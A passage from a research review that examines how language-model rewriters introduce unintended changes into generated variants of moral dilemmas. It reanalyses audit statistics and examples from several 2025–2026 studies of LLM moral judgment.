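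Continuing a text raised moral intensity much more, by 0.22 to 0.45. The models even added moral content, mostly about authority and loyalty, to texts that human annotators had labeled as non-moral. This suggests that the sentences a rewriter adds, such as those explaining a patient's death, may carry moral content nobody requested. But here the models were asked to write new sentences, so the result does not show how often a rewriter adds them unprompted.

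Greco and colleagues also asked the models to strengthen or weaken one particular moral dimension, which is closer to asking for a change in one feature. When asked to weaken it by rewriting, 10 of the 12 models reduced overall moral intensity, while EuroLLM and Aya slightly increased it. These figures average all five dimensions, so they do not show whether the other four changed.

None of these measures can be converted into a rate of drift. A rewriter could delete the patient's consent with little effect on reading difficulty or the five moral scores, and it could reword every sentence without changing any morally relevant fact. To count drift, researchers would need people to look for it in moral stories rewritten to change one feature. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten Reddit dilemmas are closer to such stories than essays or accounting ledgers are.

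### Stricter instructions

When Chang and colleagues compared models, they told them to leave everything except the requested feature unchanged, even if the result sounded awkward. Side effects were still large. With Llama 3.1 8B, removing this instruction and adding detailed instructions cut the median error in the size of the requested changes from 0.667 to 0.444. The original instruction may have limited the requested changes along with the unwanted ones, although the added instructions could also explain the improvement.

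A similar instruction worked better for computer code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python programs, so they knew the smallest correct repair. The models often changed far more than necessary. To correct a single line in one program, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and much of the new code guarded against problems nobody had mentioned. When the researchers asked the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess editing fell from 0.195 to 0.131, where 0 means no more editing than the smallest repair. The repairs also passed their tests slightly more often.

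The task may explain the difference. Fixing a bug means changing one place, while making a text more formal means changing words throughout. Changing the nurse's outcome is more like fixing a bug, so a strict instruction might work better there than the steerability study suggests. Making the narrator sound less remorseful is more like changing formality.

Researchers can also reject bad rewrites afterward, but *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, warns that a rewrite may pass its checks and still contain accidental changes, including changes to the quality the judge is supposed to assess.

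### Stronger models and training

Newer models are much better at preserving documents. Laban and colleagues found that the score after ten round trips rose from 14.7 for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, from March 2026. Models have improved less consistently at avoiding unnecessary edits. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 made small, accurate repairs, while GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting had over four times as much excess editing. Additional reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In the steerability study, larger and newer models changed the requested properties more accurately, but their side effects were about as large as those of smaller and older models.

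Generating several rewrites and keeping the best also helps. With four attempts per request, the small Llama 3.1 8B reached a median orthogonality of 0.673, lower than any larger model reached with one attempt. But Chang and colleagues could pick the best attempt automatically because they had formulas for reading difficulty and the other properties, and they had no such formula for consent or intention.

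The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The training requests named one property, either reading difficulty or formality, and the researchers then measured both. Average total error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but side effects did not clearly improve. The results table lists orthogonality, the measure of side effects, as 0.147 before training and 0.160 after, while the text gives 0.121 for the trained model. The figure before training also makes the model look better than it was, because the untrained model returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

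When the researchers rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, orthogonality fell to 0.025, but total error rose to 0.386 because the model became worse at making the requested change. A rewriter trained this way would produce fewer off-target changes, but also more variants in which the target feature hardly changed.

Training specifically for editing looks more promising. In *HyperEdit* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained to preserve unchanged text performed about 50% better at editing than a general 14-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce excess code editing to 0.050 on kinds of bugs absent from the training examples, without harming general coding ability. They could measure this improvement because they knew the smallest correct repair for each program. For a moral story, someone would first have to write the minimal variant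 by hand.

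## What happened when 2,939 everyday dilemmas were rewritten and judged again?

In a March 2026 study, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a language model to rewrite 2,939 real everyday dilemmas, and two people checked a sample for unintended changes. Trivial edits flipped few verdicts, but rewrites meant to change the narrative viewpoint flipped about a quarter of them. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' moral judgments are fragile. However, the rewriter may have changed more than the viewpoint, and the researchers may have changed the question they asked about the stories.

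### The dilemmas and the rewrites

The dilemmas came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged the variants, giving 129,156 verdicts. Newer models have since replaced all five.

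Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Any change between these answers counts as a flip. For example, a model that first blames the narrator's sister and then blames no one has flipped, even though neither answer blames the narrator.

| Group | Instruction to the rewriter | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Change one morally irrelevant detail | 6.9% |
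| Surface edit | Remove one non-essential background sentence | 7.9% |
| Surface edit | Insert one irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Persuasion cue | Add that other people support the narrator | 9.1% |
| Persuasion cue | Add that the narrator feels guilty or doubts their own actions | 10.5% |
| Persuasion cue | Add that the other party often behaves this way | 10.6% |
| Persuasion cue | Add that the narrator did nothing wrong, in the narrator's view | 11.0% |
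| Persuasion cue | Add that other people think the narrator was wrong | 11.6% |
| Persuasion cue | Add that the narrator often behaves this way | 12.1% |
| Viewpoint | Retell in the first person, without Reddit terms | 21.3% |
| Viewpoint | Retell neutrally in the third person, without Reddit terms | 27.3% |

The instructions were stricter for surface edits than for viewpoint rewrites. For surface edits, van Nuenen and Sachdeva limited deletions and alterations to about 10% of the text, and an added sentence could lengthen it by less than 15%. For viewpoint rewrites, they ruled out changes to "activities, settings, or relationships" and asked for a similar length. But they didn't repeat their ban on changing intentions or outcomes, which applied to trivial changes, and they didn't limit how many words could change. Such a limit would have been hard to set because moving a story into the third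 person alters nearly every sentence.

The third-person instruction also required the rewriter to both change the pronouns and describe events in "clear and neutral language". If a narrator calls her sister a nightmare, a rewriter that drops the insult follows the instruction, but the variant then differs from the base case in tone as well as viewpoint.

### Flip rates for each model

| Judged model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Viewpoint |
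|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had no more effect than noise. The averages support this, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 7.3% of surface edits, against a noise floor of 3.9%, and that floor is probably too high because it counts any disagreement among three readings. So surface edits changed some of GPT-4.1's verdicts. Either the model reacted to morally irrelevant details, or some of the edits changed something morally relevant.

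The researchers expected verdicts to stay the same after surface edits and viewpoint rewrites, so unintended changes are the biggest problem in those two groups. They did not treat the persuasion cues as an invariance test, because those cues add information, such as other people's opinions or a history of similar behavior, and a flip may be a sensible response to it.

### What the rewriter changed in the published examples

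Van Nuenen and Sachdeva print one example of each kind of rewrite, all from cases where at least three of the four models changed their verdict. The examples are excerpts, so a detail missing from one may appear elsewhere in the full rewrite. Because they were selected for changed verdicts, they also can't show how common any change in the rewrites was.

The third-person example comes from a dispute about a gaming chair. The narrator writes that an ex "gave me his old gaming chair cuz I needed one" and, around the time of the breakup, said to keep it. The original has no punctuation, so "after we broke up" could apply to either the gift or the permission. In the variant, the ex is a "partner", and the excerpt omits both the breakup and the narrator's need for a chair. Only the past tense of "dated" still suggests that the relationship is over.

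These details matter in deciding whose chair it is. Someone who says "keep it" after a breakup has plainly given the chair up, but a person still in the relationship may say it assuming they will still be able to use the chair.

The instructions partly explain this. The researchers asked for roles in place of names and gave "their partner" as an example, so the rewriter had a phrase to copy. But they also told it not to change relationships, and "their ex" would have satisfied both requests. They did not ask it to drop the breakup or the need.

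In another example, the researchers asked the rewriter to remove a nonessential background sentence. It removed the sentence in which a 21-year-old woman gives her height as 5'4" and her weight as 200 pounds. This was a bad choice because the discussion was about body image, and a reader might want those facts to judge whether a remark was fair, tactless or cruel. The resulting flips were counted in the 7.9% for surface edits, which should not affect the verdict.

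Several persuasion cues contain more than the researchers requested. In one dilemma, the narrator had rejected her husband's choice of gift. The researchers asked for an admission that this behavior was part of a pattern, and the rewriter added that she reacts this way "when my expectations aren't perfectly met". The variant makes her a repeat offender, as intended, but also suggests that she is a perfectionist whom no gift would please. In a dispute over a mother-in-law's car expenses, the researchers asked for a complaint that she always acts like this, and the rewriter added "expecting others to foot the bill for her luxuries". The added phrase gives her a selfish motive and presents the car as a luxury, though a car can be a necessity.

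Replacing a sentence can also remove information. One narrator had asked whether she was being "a bratty, selfish little sister", and the rewriter substituted "I feel like I messed up here". The researchers had allowed it to replace an existing self-criticism, but this replacement turns a question about selfishness into an admission of a mistake. Readers also no longer learn that she is the younger sibling, unless another sentence mentions it.

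The rewrite that made the narrator insist on being in the right dropped the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up". That sentence expresses regret, but it also reports an outburst. If the post mentions the outburst nowhere else, the rewrite removed both the offense and the remorse, and these two changes would push a verdict in opposite directions.

Adding self-justification to the narrator's account increased blame on the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. The study suggests that models treat self-defense as a sign of low credibility. But the rewriter was also instructed to remove contradictory statements such as "I probably overreacted", so some of the extra blame may come from the missing remorse.

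The paper's longest example raises the same problem. A man tries to nudge his girlfriend away from caffeinated tea because caffeine has often made her anxious, and he asks whether he was wrong to question her decision. The rewriter replaced that closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the two versions factually identical. The events are the same, but the man now sounds sure of himself instead of doubtful, and the story no longer ends by naming the act to be judged. A model might now judge his attitude instead of whether he should have questioned her decision.

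The other five examples seem to have no unintended morally relevant changes, at least in the excerpts. Both sentences about other people's opinions follow the wording the researchers suggested. One surface edit adds that a conversation took place over breakfast, and another adds that the weather was unusually warm. In the first-person example, only the question's wording changes.

The weather example is weaker evidence of fragile judgment than it seems, even though no sensible judge would change a verdict because of a warm day. If each model flipped independently on 8% of variants, at least three of the four would flip on about 0.2% of them, or roughly six of the 2,939. The real number of coincidences is probably higher, because the models tend to flip on the same stories. An example like this could therefore turn up even if weather had no effect, so the caption's claim that minimal changes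 "consistently" cause instability is too strong.

In six of the eleven examples, the rewriter made a change that the researchers had not clearly requested and that some readers would weigh in their judgment. Measuring how often this happens would require checking variants regardless of whether the judgment flipped.

### The audit of 100 variants

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two raters check 100 variants, and they report that 94% passed all checks. An appendix gives the answers to each question.

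| Question | Rater 1 "yes" | Rater 2 "yes" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core conflict preserved | 100 | 100 | 100% | Undefined |
| Target feature changed | 100 | 98 | 98% | 0.00 |
| Unintended changes | 19 | 8 | 75% | −0.04 |
| Coherent text | 99 | 95 | 96% | 0.32 |
| Overall pass | 99 | 95 | 94% | −0.02 |

The calculations below assume that a "yes" to unintended changes means the rater found one. This is very likely, because otherwise the raters would have found unintended changes in 81 and 92 of the variants and still passed almost all of them.

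The appendix doesn't state how many variants both raters marked, but the other figures determine it. Let $x$ be that number. The raters agreed on 75 variants and so disagreed on 25, and each disagreement is a variant that only one of them marked:

$$(19 - x) + (8 - x) = 25$$

This gives $x = 1$, so both raters saw an unintended change in only one variant, and at least one of them saw a change in 19 + 8 − 1 = 26. Two people marking 19 and 8 variants at random would overlap on 1.5 variants on average, so the raters agreed no more often than chance would predict.

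The same method shows that exactly 94 variants passed overall with both raters, which is evidently the source of the 94% in the text. The other six failed with at least one rater. Even if all six were among the 26 variants in which one or both raters marked an unintended change, at least 20 of those 26 still passed with both raters.

"Passed all checks" therefore can't mean that the variants contained no unintended changes. Rater 1 marked 19 variants as changed but failed only one overall, so the raters must have treated most of these changes as tolerable. That may have been right, since an unintended change from Tuesday to Thursday, for example, is harmless. But the published figures give only the rate of off-target changes. They don't show which changes the raters found or whether any could have altered a verdict, so the rate of drift is unknown.

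Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the low kappa values to the raters giving nearly the same answer every time. This is a good explanation for the question about the target feature, which the raters answered "yes" 100 and 98 times, but not for the question about unintended changes. If all 8 variants that rater 2 marked had been among the 19 that rater 1 marked, kappa would have been 0.54. It was −0.04 because the raters marked different texts.

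The changes could be real even though the raters disagreed about them. Most variants may have contained some small alteration, with each rater noticing or reporting a different few. Or the raters may have had different ideas of what "unintended" means, which is plausible because the instructions let the rewriter replace sentences and remove contradictions. The audit supports only a range, from the one variant that both raters marked to the 26 that at least one did.

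The appendix also doesn't break down its results by kind of rewrite. If the 100 variants were spread evenly over the eleven kinds, only about 18 were viewpoint rewrites, the group with by far the most flips and the most rewording. Pooling them with careful edits to details such as the weather could hide a high rate of unintended changes in that group.

### Viewpoint as a sign of fragile judgment

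Van Nuenen and Sachdeva class the viewpoint rewrites as preserving the dilemma, so they expected the verdict to stay the same. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, they found that the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed. On their account, the models use the narrative voice as a cue for assigning blame even though the conflict is the same.

Other experiments show that perspective can affect a model's verdict even when the story is unchanged. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), researchers told models to imagine being either the narrator of a dilemma or the narrator's opponent. On a scale where lower scores mean more blame for the narrator, GPT-4o averaged 2.72 when it judged from outside, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern. But the models may have taken the instruction as a request for that person's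 opinion, so the result shows that they can adopt a side but is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

*ABHBench* (2026) comes closer to changing only the viewpoint. It casts a model as an android that must decide whether to shoot, and compares this with a third-person version made by replacing pronouns mechanically where possible and rewriting only the opening and the instructions. Perspective still changed the models' decisions, in directions that varied by model. But the rewritten instructions also changed the question from what the model would do as the android to what it would prefer as an observer.

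Expecting no change in verdicts at all is also hard to justify, because a first-person story is testimony from someone with an interest in the verdict. If a man writes "I only shouted because she ignored me for an hour", a careful reader wonders what she would say. "The main person shouted because their partner ignored them for an hour" sounds like an established fact, even though the rewriter just replaced the pronouns and removed "only". A judge can sensibly discount the first version a little, and so reach a different verdict on the second.

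### Viewpoint as a change of content

The paper concedes that viewpoint rewrites can shift implied agency, the salience of intent and social distance. This matters most here because the 24.3% figure is evidence of instability only if the content stayed the same.

Each of these shifts can happen within a sentence. These are invented examples:

> I ended up telling my mom about it, because I was worried about him.
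>
> The main person told their mother about the friend's behavior out of concern.

"Ended up" makes the telling sound less deliberate than "told" does. The worry, which had its own clause, is now three words at the end. "My mom" is more intimate than "their mother", and a reader may be more forgiving of someone who confides in a mom. No fact has changed outright, and a rater checking for unintended changes could reasonably accept all of these.

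The surface edits partly test this explanation. The same rewriter, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced them and output the whole post each time, but the flip rate was only 7.5%. So passing a story through the rewriter does not by itself flip a quarter of verdicts. However, the surface edits left at least about 90% of the text unchanged, while a change of viewpoint can affect almost every sentence, so the viewpoint variants could still have drifted much more.

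A stricter instruction might reduce that drift. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) turned posts from the same forum into third-person stories and told the rewriter to keep every material fact and add none. In the gaming chair story, a rewriter that obeyed this instruction would have kept the breakup. But the rewriter also had to end each story with "Did Person A act wrongly?", which is not the question the poster asked. The paper compared only the substance of the two verdicts, ignoring differences in sympathy or tone.

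### Viewpoint as a change of question

Posts on r/AmItheAsshole are already in the first person, so when van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a first-person version, the rewriter had no viewpoint to change. It had to remove Reddit terms and end with a general question about blame. In the published example, "AITA" ("Am I the asshole") became "Am I at fault". Still, 21.3% of verdicts flipped in this group, compared with 27.3% for the third-person versions. Most of the effect they attribute to viewpoint therefore also appears when the viewpoint stays the same.

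Something else must explain those flips. The rewriter may have made off-target changes while it was removing the Reddit terms. But the appendix also shows that the judged models had to choose from different labels:

| Who is to blame | Original post | First-person variant | Third-person variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator | You're the Asshole | At fault | Main person at fault |
| The other party | Not the Asshole | Not at fault | Others at fault |
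| Both | Everyone Sucks Here | Everyone at fault | Everyone at fault |
| Neither | No Assholes Here | No one at fault | No one at fault |

The appendix has a second set of first-person labels that use "in the wrong" instead of "at fault". The question in the third-person prompt is whether the main person is "the asshole", but the labels are about fault.

Being an asshole is different from being at fault. A driver who crashes after misreading a road sign is at fault without being an asshole, and someone who gloats over a rival's bad luck may be an asshole even if they aren't at fault for anything. A model can therefore give different answers about whether someone is an asshole and whether they are at fault without contradicting itself.

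It is unclear how far the study kept the question constant. The methods section mentions both format-specific prompts and identical instructions, which could be compatible if "identical" refers to the general task and not to the labels. The study also mapped the answers onto broader categories to compare formats, which would hardly have been necessary if the labels had been the same. Most likely, the question changed along with the story.

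The labels could also explain the direction of the flips. After the viewpoint rewrites, the models less often blamed one side alone and more often blamed everyone or no one. If a narrator behaved well and a friend simply misunderstood, "Not the Asshole" sounds right, even though the prompt defines it to mean that the other party is to blame. A model might then switch to "No one at fault" because "Others at fault" sounds wrong. A model might also be more likely to choose "Everyone at fault" than the harsher "Everyone Sucks Here". But neutral narration could produce the same shift, because it gives less weight to the narrator's side of the story.

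In the paper's breakdown, which appears to cover the viewpoint rewrites, 55.1% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. Since 24.3% of verdicts flipped, about 13% of all verdicts switched between blaming and clearing the narrator. The remaining flips were moves such as the one from "other party" to "no one", where the labels have their most obvious influence.

Other researchers have found that the wording of a moral question affects models' answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models largely agreed with people on whether patients were *responsible* for harmful behavior, but were much less likely than people to say the patients were at *fault*, even though the scenario was identical. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites earlier work in which the wording of a question, the order of its options and the choice of labels all shifted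 models' answers.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the effect of the prompt on 100 unaltered posts. The verdict flipped 22.8% of the time when the prompt asked for the explanation first, and 22.5% of the time when the instructions were moved into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task. These rates are almost as high as the 24.3% for changes in viewpoint. The paper describes the moved instructions as identical, but the versions in its appendix are shorter and define some labels differently, so this comparison also involves a change in wording.

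When the researchers gave the models only the story, without asking for a verdict or offering labels, 55.0% of the verdicts differed from the originals. Part of this gap comes from measurement, because another model had to infer the verdict from each free-form answer. On 59 answers, it matched one human rater only 47.5% of the time and the other 55.9%.

Models that reason at length before answering were only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts on 67.8% of texts without extended thinking and on 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek, the figure rose from 58.6% to 61.3% with the reasoning version.

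These tests show that prompts can change verdicts often enough to account for the flips, but none of them kept the story fixed and changed only the labels, so they don't show that the labels were responsible. The effect also differed by model. GPT-4.1 flipped on 39% of the unaltered posts when the instructions moved, more than twice its 17.2% on the viewpoint rewrites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped on 11% when the instructions moved and 13% when the explanation came first, but on 22.8% of the viewpoint rewrites. Unless Claude is unusually sensitive to labels, a change of question is unlikely to account for all of its flips. The rest would then come from the rewritten stories or from Claude's own fragile judgment.

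Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the models judge each unaltered post 15 times. They used 14 of the verdicts to measure how much each model's verdicts varied, and compared the verdicts on the rewritten versions with the remaining one. The more a model's verdicts on a post varied, the more likely its verdict was to flip after a rewrite. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at low uncertainty and 35% to 55% at high uncertainty. This pattern doesn't show whether the rewrites changed anything morally relevant, because a borderline verdict can easily flip over an irrelevant pronoun, a missing breakup or a new label.

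## How often do other generated variants contain unintended changes?

How often unintended changes occur in rewritten moral cases is unknown. Apart from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, at least three groups had language models rewrite moral cases in 2026 and had people check the results, but none reports how many variants contained an unintended change. Their published examples and checking methods still show how such changes could pass the checks. The clearest rate comes from a study of edited research papers, in which raters judged that about one in five variants had changed more than necessary.

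### Three versions of a kidnapping

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) studies whether context makes models more willing to break moral rules. Its dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, builds on an existing collection of short dilemmas that each challenge a rule such as "Do not kill". GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each dilemma. The consequentialist variant spells out the good that breaking the rule would do, the emotional variant describes suffering vividly, and the relational variant replaces a stranger with someone close to the decision-maker. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes the same.

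Twenty-two models then chose between following and breaking the rule. Most average shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points toward breaking it. Because this is a directional test, drift would make a shift look like the effect of the wrong feature, rather than make a consistent model look inconsistent.

In the published example, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist variant adds that this "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang". The base case may already include the innocent deaths, since the hostages need saving, but preventing further crimes is a new benefit. Sauter and Schirmer describe their variants as preserving the physical consequences of the base case. Even if the model being judged ignored emphasis and only counted benefits, this variant would still strengthen the case for killing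 the leader.

The emotional variant adds the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help breaking through the recording". The base case doesn't mention a recording. The recording is evidence that the hostages were alive when it was made, and the screams suggest that they are being hurt or expect to be. Their terror is also a harm in itself. A reader who had already imagined frightened hostages learns little from this description, but one who had imagined them sitting quietly in a locked room learns that the harm is worse than they thought. To test the effect of vividness alone, the base case would have to report the same suffering in flat language, such as "In a recording, the hostages scream and ask for help."

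In the relational variant, the victims are "your family". This may reduce the number of lives at stake, since a group of hostages could be thirty people and a family could be four. GPT-4o was supposed to keep the number constant, but the base case says only "a group". The decision-maker's role may also have changed. A reader can take "you" in the base case to be a police officer, but a relative of the victims is more likely to be acting as a private citizen, and people disagree about whether private citizens may kill in such cases.

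These variants all come from one dilemma, so they aren't enough to estimate a rate. But researchers usually print examples they are happy with, so this is probably not the only dilemma with such additions.

Most of the changes were probably short. The base cases average 36 words, the relational variants 38, the consequentialist variants 46 and the emotional variants 49, though these averages cover slightly different sets of dilemmas. Short changes leave less room for lost details than a full retelling does, but ten extra words are enough to add a recording or a second reason to kill someone.

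The uneven amounts of new material may not explain why the models responded most to the consequentialist variants and least to the relational ones. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the relational variants shifted people's choices the most (12.2 percentage points) and the consequentialist variants the least (8.3 points), so people at least did not respond in proportion to the number of added words. However, the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the order could easily be different in a larger survey.

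### From 680 dilemmas to 302

Sauter and Schirmer started with 680 dilemmas and ended with 302 base cases. The drop mostly reflects factors other than how often GPT-4o failed.

Before GPT-4o generated any variants, the researchers removed 136 dilemmas because earlier annotators had not agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule. Of the remaining 544, they dropped another 242 that had no usable variant. Some variations were infeasible, such as a relational variant of a dilemma that involves only one person, and the researchers removed others after reviewing the texts by hand for naturalness and feasibility. The paper does not report how many dilemmas were lost at each step, or whether the reviewers rejected any variant because it changed something other than what was intended.

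The losses also varied widely by rule. Of the 55 dilemmas about killing, 49 have a relational variant, compared with only one of the 56 about cheating, and none of the cheating dilemmas has an emotional variant. Cheating on an exam seldom has a victim who could scream or be your brother, so this pattern probably reflects what the dilemmas allow and is weak evidence of how faithfully GPT-4o rewrote them.

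A review for naturalness can miss unintended changes, such as the recording of the hostages, which sounds natural enough to keep. It might also reject a variant that changes only the target feature because the wording is clumsy.

### What a similarity of 0.90 measures

Sauter and Schirmer also used embeddings to compare some of their *base cases* with the original dilemmas. They had altered these base cases, for instance by changing relational terms so that the relational variant could introduce a relative. Similarity between the altered base cases and the originals averaged 0.90 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.27 for randomly paired dilemmas. This shows that the altered base cases were still about the same situations, but the check did not include the variants.

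Running the same check on the variants would not have ruled out drift either. Take the nurse's story, in which the patient "has read about the risks and agreed to take it", and replace "agreed" with "refused". A simple way to compare the two texts is to list how often each word occurs and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The base case has 26 words: "the" and "patient" occur three times each, "a" twice, and 18 other words once each. The squared length of its list is therefore 9 + 9 + 4 + 18 = 40. The variant's is the same, and the two lists share everything except one word:

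$$\cos\theta = \frac{39}{\sqrt{40}\,\sqrt{40}} = 0.975$$

The score is close to the maximum, even though the nurse is now giving an experimental drug to somebody who refused it. Embeddings capture more than word counts, so they might reflect more of the difference. But they also produce high scores for texts that share a subject and most of their wording, and they aren't designed to give a change in consent more weight than a change in the day of the week.

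### Anika, who works as a nurse

A stricter instruction can prevent some kinds of drift. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write short moral stories and then add irrelevant details to them. The eight models being evaluated listed the morally relevant features of each story with and without the additions. This tests the invariance of the feature lists rather than of verdicts.

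The researchers told GPT-5.4 not to change the existing wording. Deleting the additions from the one variant they print restores the original story word for word, so nothing is missing and no sentence has changed in tone. The remaining question is whether the additions matter morally.

In the story, the Patels meet every New Year to divide up the care of their aging relatives. Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency. Her father objects that the tradition binds the family together, and Anika replies that it pushes the same women into unpaid work. GPT-5.4 added a ticking clock and creaking chairs, which are harmless, but it also added that Anika "works as a nurse".

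The fact that she is a nurse is hard to call irrelevant in a dispute about who should look after elderly relatives. Some readers will think that a nurse is unusually well placed to help and has less excuse for leaving the work to strangers. Others will trust her more when she says that an agency could do it. The researchers had deliberately asked for some details that would matter morally in other circumstances, and this one seems to matter in a story about caregiving.

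GPT-5.4 also added a "soft sigh from her mother" right after the sentence about women and unpaid work. A reader could easily conclude that the mother is one of those women, or that she is disappointed in her daughter.

Kilov and colleagues used two checks that might have caught such additions. The automatic one used a dictionary that scores over 3,000 words for their moral associations. The researchers accepted a variant only if its ratio of moral to non-moral words was lower than the original's. Suppose a 100-word story has 20 moral words and 80 others, a ratio of 0.25. A variant that adds 2 moral words and 38 neutral ones has a ratio of 22 / 118, or 0.19, so it passes despite the new moral content. The ratio also doesn't account for grammar. Putting "not" before "agreed" probably lowers it slightly, because the text gains a neutral word. The researchers describe using this check after the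 first round of additions, but don't say whether they repeated it after the second, which added the details with moral potential.

For the other check, two experts read a sample of the variants. After 30, they had "almost total agreement" that the additions were irrelevant to the dilemmas, but the paper doesn't report how many they agreed on. Even if both experts had judged the additions irrelevant in all 30, the 95% confidence interval for the share of variants with a relevant addition would run from 0% to about 11%, or up to roughly a hundred of the benchmark's 1,000 stories.

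Drift may have affected the results slightly. After the additions, five of the eight models listed a significantly different number of features. Kilov and colleagues suggest that the models were dividing up the same moral content differently, although they admit that their measure may be too coarse to detect a real moral shift. A model that correctly put Anika's job on its second list would also have changed its count. But drift can't be the main explanation, because the counts changed for at least seven of the eight models when the researchers left the stories untouched and put an unrelated text in front of them.

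### Correcting every sentence by hand

Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) made the most thorough check, in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*. To test whether models judge a sentence differently depending on its subject, they took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" and asked Llama 3.3 70B to change the subject to "you", "he", "they" and so on, seven versions in all.

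The rewriting task was unusually easy, with short sentences and a worked example in the instructions, but Fernandes and colleagues still noticed errors. They therefore checked all 3,850 rewritten sentences and corrected the bad ones by hand. The paper doesn't say how many they corrected or what was wrong with them. If they kept the uncorrected output, comparing it with the final sentences would give an error rate based on far more rewrites than any other check described here, though some of the errors may have been purely grammatical.

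The correction also could not guarantee that the sentences were morally equivalent. Somebody who says "I deserve a raise" stands to gain, so a judge might reasonably trust the third-person version more, as with the Reddit posts.

The gender labels, phrases such as "as a man" inserted after the first pronoun, raise a bigger problem. They produce sentences like "I, as a man, deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." People don't usually mention their gender in such a sentence unless they think it matters. The sentence therefore suggests that being a man is part of the reason for the raise, and a model that labels this claim unfair isn't necessarily biased against men.

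This hint mainly distorts comparisons between sentences with and without a label. It affects comparisons between labels less, because "as a woman" and "as a non-binary person" are equally odd. In the study's strongest results, which compare labels, the models were generally most likely to call a sentence fair if it was about a non-binary person and least likely if it was about a man. Some of this difference could still come from the hint, since an appeal to one's identity may sound different coming from a member of a group that often faces discrimination at work. The paper treats all versions as semantically equivalent.

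### Edits to research papers

An actual rate is available only for texts other than moral scenarios. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to plant flaws in published AI papers, then tested whether automatic reviewers detected them. One edit lowered a reported score from 0.907 to 0.807. Like changing "recovers" to "dies", this edit alters very little text, but anything else that depends on the number may have to change too.

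Three researchers with a background in language technology judged 92 variants from 10 papers and found that 90.2% damaged the paper's reasoning as intended, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal, meaning that they altered only what they had to. So about 19 of the 92 changed too much, and about 9 failed to change the target feature. Another language model had already screened the variants and sent back those it considered unsuitable.

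Some of the excess changes may have been harmless, such as a rephrased neighboring sentence, so the remaining 20.6% is closer to a rate of off-target changes than of drift.

Dycke and Gurevych report an agreement score of 0.57 on minimality, based on 25 variants that more than one person had rated. This looks far better than the kappa of −0.04 for unintended changes in the Reddit audit, but the two figures come from different formulas. Dycke and Gurevych used a statistic called $S$, which assumes that raters who guess will choose each answer equally often. For a yes-or-no question with two raters,

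$$S = 2P_o - 1$$

where $P_o$ is again the share of items on which they agree. A score of 0.57 thus corresponds to agreement on about 79% of items. The Reddit raters agreed on 75%, which would give them an $S$ of 0.50. In the other direction, if Dycke and Gurevych's raters each answered "minimal" 79.4% of the time, their kappa would be about 0.34. They still did better than the Reddit raters, but much of the apparent gap comes from the choice of statistic.

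They also had an easier job, because the researchers highlighted the edits for them. Someone comparing two unmarked versions of a long text can miss a change.

Dycke and Gurevych used a smaller model, Phi-4, for edits meant to preserve the content, such as switching between American and British spelling or between active and passive sentences. One of them inspected 10 variants of each of the four kinds of edit and found that all 40 preserved the meaning. It makes sense that these edits were safer, since changing the spelling doesn't require changing the facts. The check is limited, though, because it relied on a single reader who had helped design the edits.

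### The reported rates

| Study | Rewriter | Text | Question for the checkers | Number checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reddit dilemmas | Are there unintended changes? | 100 variants | One rater marked 19 and the other 8, with 1 in common |
| Sauter and Schirmer | GPT-4o | Short dilemmas | Is the variant natural and feasible? | Not stated | 585 variants kept, no count of drift |
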